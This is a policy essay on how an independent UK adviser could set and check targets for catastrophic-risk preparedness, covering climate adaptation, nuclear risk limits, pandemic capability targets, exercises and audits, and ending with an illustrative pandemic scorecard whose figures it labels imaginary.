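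On 13 July the government adopted the CCC's planning assumption of at least 2°C of warming by 2050. Defra's *Building a more resilient UK* (2026) repeated the promise of measurable objectives in 2028. Baroness Brown, who chairs the adaptation committee, welcomed the announcement and asked for "significantly more funding". The CCC had also recommended a maximum temperature for workplaces. *Taking climate adaptation seriously* (2026), a campaigning digest from New Economy Brief, criticised ministers in December for staying silent when trade unions called for one.

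An adviser without a target can therefore press for one, and the CCC has made some progress. But if ministers keep to their timetable, they will set the objectives three years later than the CCC asked and 20 years after the Climate Change Act. How the country should measure progress is still an open question, and is one of those in the Environmental Audit Committee's *New inquiry* (2026).

### When the adviser sets its own target

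The Climate Change Committee (2026) now measures adaptation against government targets or, where there are none, against its own proposals. Rosa Hodgkin and Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government welcomed the proposals as a "helpful leg up" for ministers. They also suggested, in *The Climate Change Committee analysis is clear*, that auditors and select committees follow up on departments' progress.

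If the adviser sets its own target, journalists and MPs have a number to quote before 2028, but ministers can easily reply that they never agreed to it. An adviser that sets a target and then judges the government against it is also making a political choice about how much safety is worth paying for, which is what critics of unelected experts object to. Setting such targets seems justified as a temporary measure, provided the adviser clearly labels them as its own.

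Extreme risks are the ones most likely to be left out of the analysis. The Climate Change Committee (CCC) estimated that adaptation would require investment of around £11 billion a year, but its *Well-Adapted UK Adaptation investment analysis* (2026) explains that this figure covers mainly known and partly quantifiable risks. The CCC excluded catastrophic risks because there was little clear evidence about what would work against them, although it thought that these and other hard-to-quantify risks could account for a large share of the damage. An adviser concerned only with catastrophic risks could not exclude them, so it would need a substitute for a target.

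### A limit on tolerable risk

Serious nuclear accidents are also too rare to count, so the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, uses numerical limits instead. For accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people, it expects the total chance at a site to be below 1 in 100,000 a year and treats 1 in 10 million as the level to aim for. Between those figures, the operator has to keep making improvements unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

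Engineers can estimate such small chances by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps, valves and generators, which fail fairly often. The method goes wrong when they overlook a way the accident could happen. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the back-up generators at once, so treating their failures as independent would have badly understated the danger. An operator who wants a lower estimate can leave out a scenario that raises it, and outsiders may not notice.

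There are no comparable failure rates for a virus that jumps from animals to people, let alone for a person who decides to release a virus. A tolerable-risk limit could work for a high-security laboratory, but probably not for pandemics as a whole. Parliament would have to set the limit, because it is a judgement about how much money to spend to prevent a given number of deaths. Somebody makes that judgement even when there is no formal limit. The Council for Science and Technology (CST), which advises the prime minister, warned that protecting everywhere against every climate risk is unaffordable, and that the UK has no strategy for the risks that remain.

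### Asking experts for a probability

An adviser could instead ask specialists how likely a catastrophe is and publish the answer every year. This works well for some hazards. Richard Millar, the CCC's head of adaptation, told the Environmental Audit Committee that the UK now has about a 4% chance of reaching 40°C in a typical year. He could draw on long weather records and well-understood physics.

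Experts disagree widely about how likely pandemics and other global catastrophes are. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, for the chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median specialist said 20% and the median superforecaster said 9%, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Nobody can score those answers until the end of the century, and even then one outcome would not show which group had judged the odds better.

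The average also depends on whom the adviser invites. A department that wanted a reassuring figure could favour sceptics, and a researcher seeking funds has reason to give a high estimate. The adviser should therefore choose the panel by a published rule, without the sponsor department's involvement. It would learn more by asking the same people each year which policies had raised or lowered the risk, and why, than by asking for a single number. Ministers can be asked to respond to those reasons, whereas a probability alone gives them no recommendation to comply with.

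### Targets for what the country can do

A capability target sets how fast or how well the country should be able to act. In 2021 the UK used its G7 presidency to promote the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Regulators first authorised a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

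Nobody can observe the 100 days until there is another pandemic, but ordinary outbreaks test some of the same skills. Under a target called 7-1-7, health authorities should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, report it within one more day and complete the first steps of a response within another seven. Outbreaks of measles and food poisoning let an adviser measure this every year. They are an imperfect guide, because doctors would not recognise a new virus as they do measles.

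Departments can meet these targets on paper by choosing when to start counting the days, or by practising on a virus for which researchers already have most of a vaccine. A vaccine authorised on day 100 also does little good if the factory can fill only a few thousand vials. Each target therefore has to specify the starting point, the type of pathogen and the number of people the vaccine must reach.

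The adviser could recommend a capability target, ministers could set it and Parliament could approve it, as with carbon budgets. Ministers might resist, since they were less likely to accept the CCC's mitigation advice when it contained a target or deadline. Capability targets are still the best substitute available, because ministers can accept them in advance and others can check whether they have been met before a disaster.

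### Exercises and stress tests

An adviser needs a test to do this checking. Since 2014 the Bank of England has regularly tested whether large banks could survive an imaginary deep recession, and published the results. A bank that does badly has to strengthen its finances. These tests use figures from the banks' accounts, but a pandemic exercise also has to check whether people answer the phone, laboratories receive their samples and care homes know whom to ask for help.

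An exercise measures performance in one scenario on one day. Its organisers can make it easy by announcing the date, avoiding the hardest decisions or stopping before exhausted staff begin to fall ill. Departments may also write the scenario they are tested on. An outside adviser could write it instead and run smaller drills without notice.

Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a summary of findings published within three months. The UK ran one, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. But the main failure after Exercise Cygnus in 2016 was that actions were left unfinished, so the most useful annual figure may be the number of overdue actions. Officials could lower that number without being better prepared, by agreeing only to easy actions or marking an action complete after only writing a memo about it, so the adviser would have to decide when an action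 was finished.

### The trouble with worst-case scenarios

British planners already have a rough measure. For each danger in the National Security Risk Assessment, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version they consider plausible enough to prepare for. They then rate its likelihood and impact. In the pandemic scenario in the 2023 National Risk Register, half the population falls ill, about 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 die.

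Planners can use such figures to work out how many beds or masks they might need, but not to tell whether the country is becoming safer. The register put the likelihood of that pandemic between 5% and 25% over five years, so a policy that cut the chance from 20% to 10% would not change the rating.

In 2021 the Lords committee on risk planning objected that the assessment treated risks largely in isolation, although a power cut can disable hospitals, phones and water pumps together. It also thought planners neglected unlikely but very damaging events, and wanted them to consider how vulnerable the country was as well as how likely each event seemed.

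The Covid-19 Inquiry criticised planning that relied on a single scenario for each risk. The influenza scenario that dominated pandemic planning largely assumed that infection would spread, so officials planned how to cope with mass deaths and thought much less about preventing them. The Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, wanted a range of scenarios that varied the disease and included the combined effects of several emergencies.

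The word "reasonable" makes a scenario easy to game, because a department that cannot afford to prepare for a severe version has a reason to call it implausible. Departments write the scenarios for their own risks, with central officials and scientists to challenge them, so an adviser could usefully publish a harsher alternative whenever it disagreed. Planning for a range of scenarios costs more, and ministers would still have to choose openly which ones to fund.

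### Checking that a plan exists

The cheapest substitute for a target is an audit of whether each department has a current plan, a named person in charge and a budget. An audit can catch real failures, such as a lapsed laboratory contract. The National Audit Office or the adviser could do one every year against a published list.

An audit is also the easiest measure for a department to satisfy without making anyone safer, because the department can always write another document. The CCC's 2025 adaptation report gave three good grades for plans, two of them to the rail network and major roads, but it rated delivery on both as only "limited". The UK's second place in a 2019 index of countries' readiness for outbreaks is a more serious warning, given the country's high death toll from Covid-19. An audit should therefore be a minimum requirement and never count as evidence of readiness by itself.

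### A scorecard for pandemics

The following scorecard is an illustration with imaginary requirements and readings. A real adviser would need months of consultation to choose the requirements.

| Line | Requirement | This year's reading | What ministers would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests per day, 30 days after scientists sequence a new virus | 500,000 | 310,000, from an unannounced drill | Comply or explain |
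| Ordinary outbreaks detected within seven days | 90% | 78% (47 of 60) | Comply or explain |
| Usable protective equipment, at the rate of use in the agreed scenario | 16 weeks | 11 weeks, from a warehouse count | Comply or explain |
| Exercise actions more than a year overdue | None | 9 | Comply or explain |
| Days to authorise a vaccine against a familiar type of virus | 100 | 160, estimated from rehearsals | Response |
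| Yearly chance of a pandemic worse than Covid-19 | None | 0.5% to 3%, across the expert panel | Response |
| Range of diseases that plans cover | None | Too narrow, in the adviser's judgement | Response |

Comply or explain suits the first four lines because ministers control most of what is needed and an outsider can check the result. When ministers set the requirement, they would have to adopt the adviser's figure or publish reasons for a weaker one. If a later measurement fell short of the requirement, they would have to commit to closing the gap by a stated date or explain why they would not. A health secretary might reasonably answer that 16 weeks of masks would cost too much and that a factory on standby could cover the last five. The adviser could then check that claim by inspecting the factory.

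The vaccine line's reading depends on assumptions about clinical trials that nobody has run, even though it looks just as precise. If ministers had to justify a 60-day gap, they would dispute the estimate and might well win. A duty to respond is enough for that line until rehearsals provide better data. The last two lines set no requirement for ministers to comply with, although the judgement about the range of diseases might have mattered most before Covid-19.

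The scorecard has no total, because weeks of mask supply and days of vaccine development have no common unit, and a good average could hide an empty stockpile. Departments would still be tempted to neglect whatever the scorecard left out. The adviser could counter this by testing one extra capability each year without announcing it in advance, while keeping the main measures fixed so that readers can compare years.
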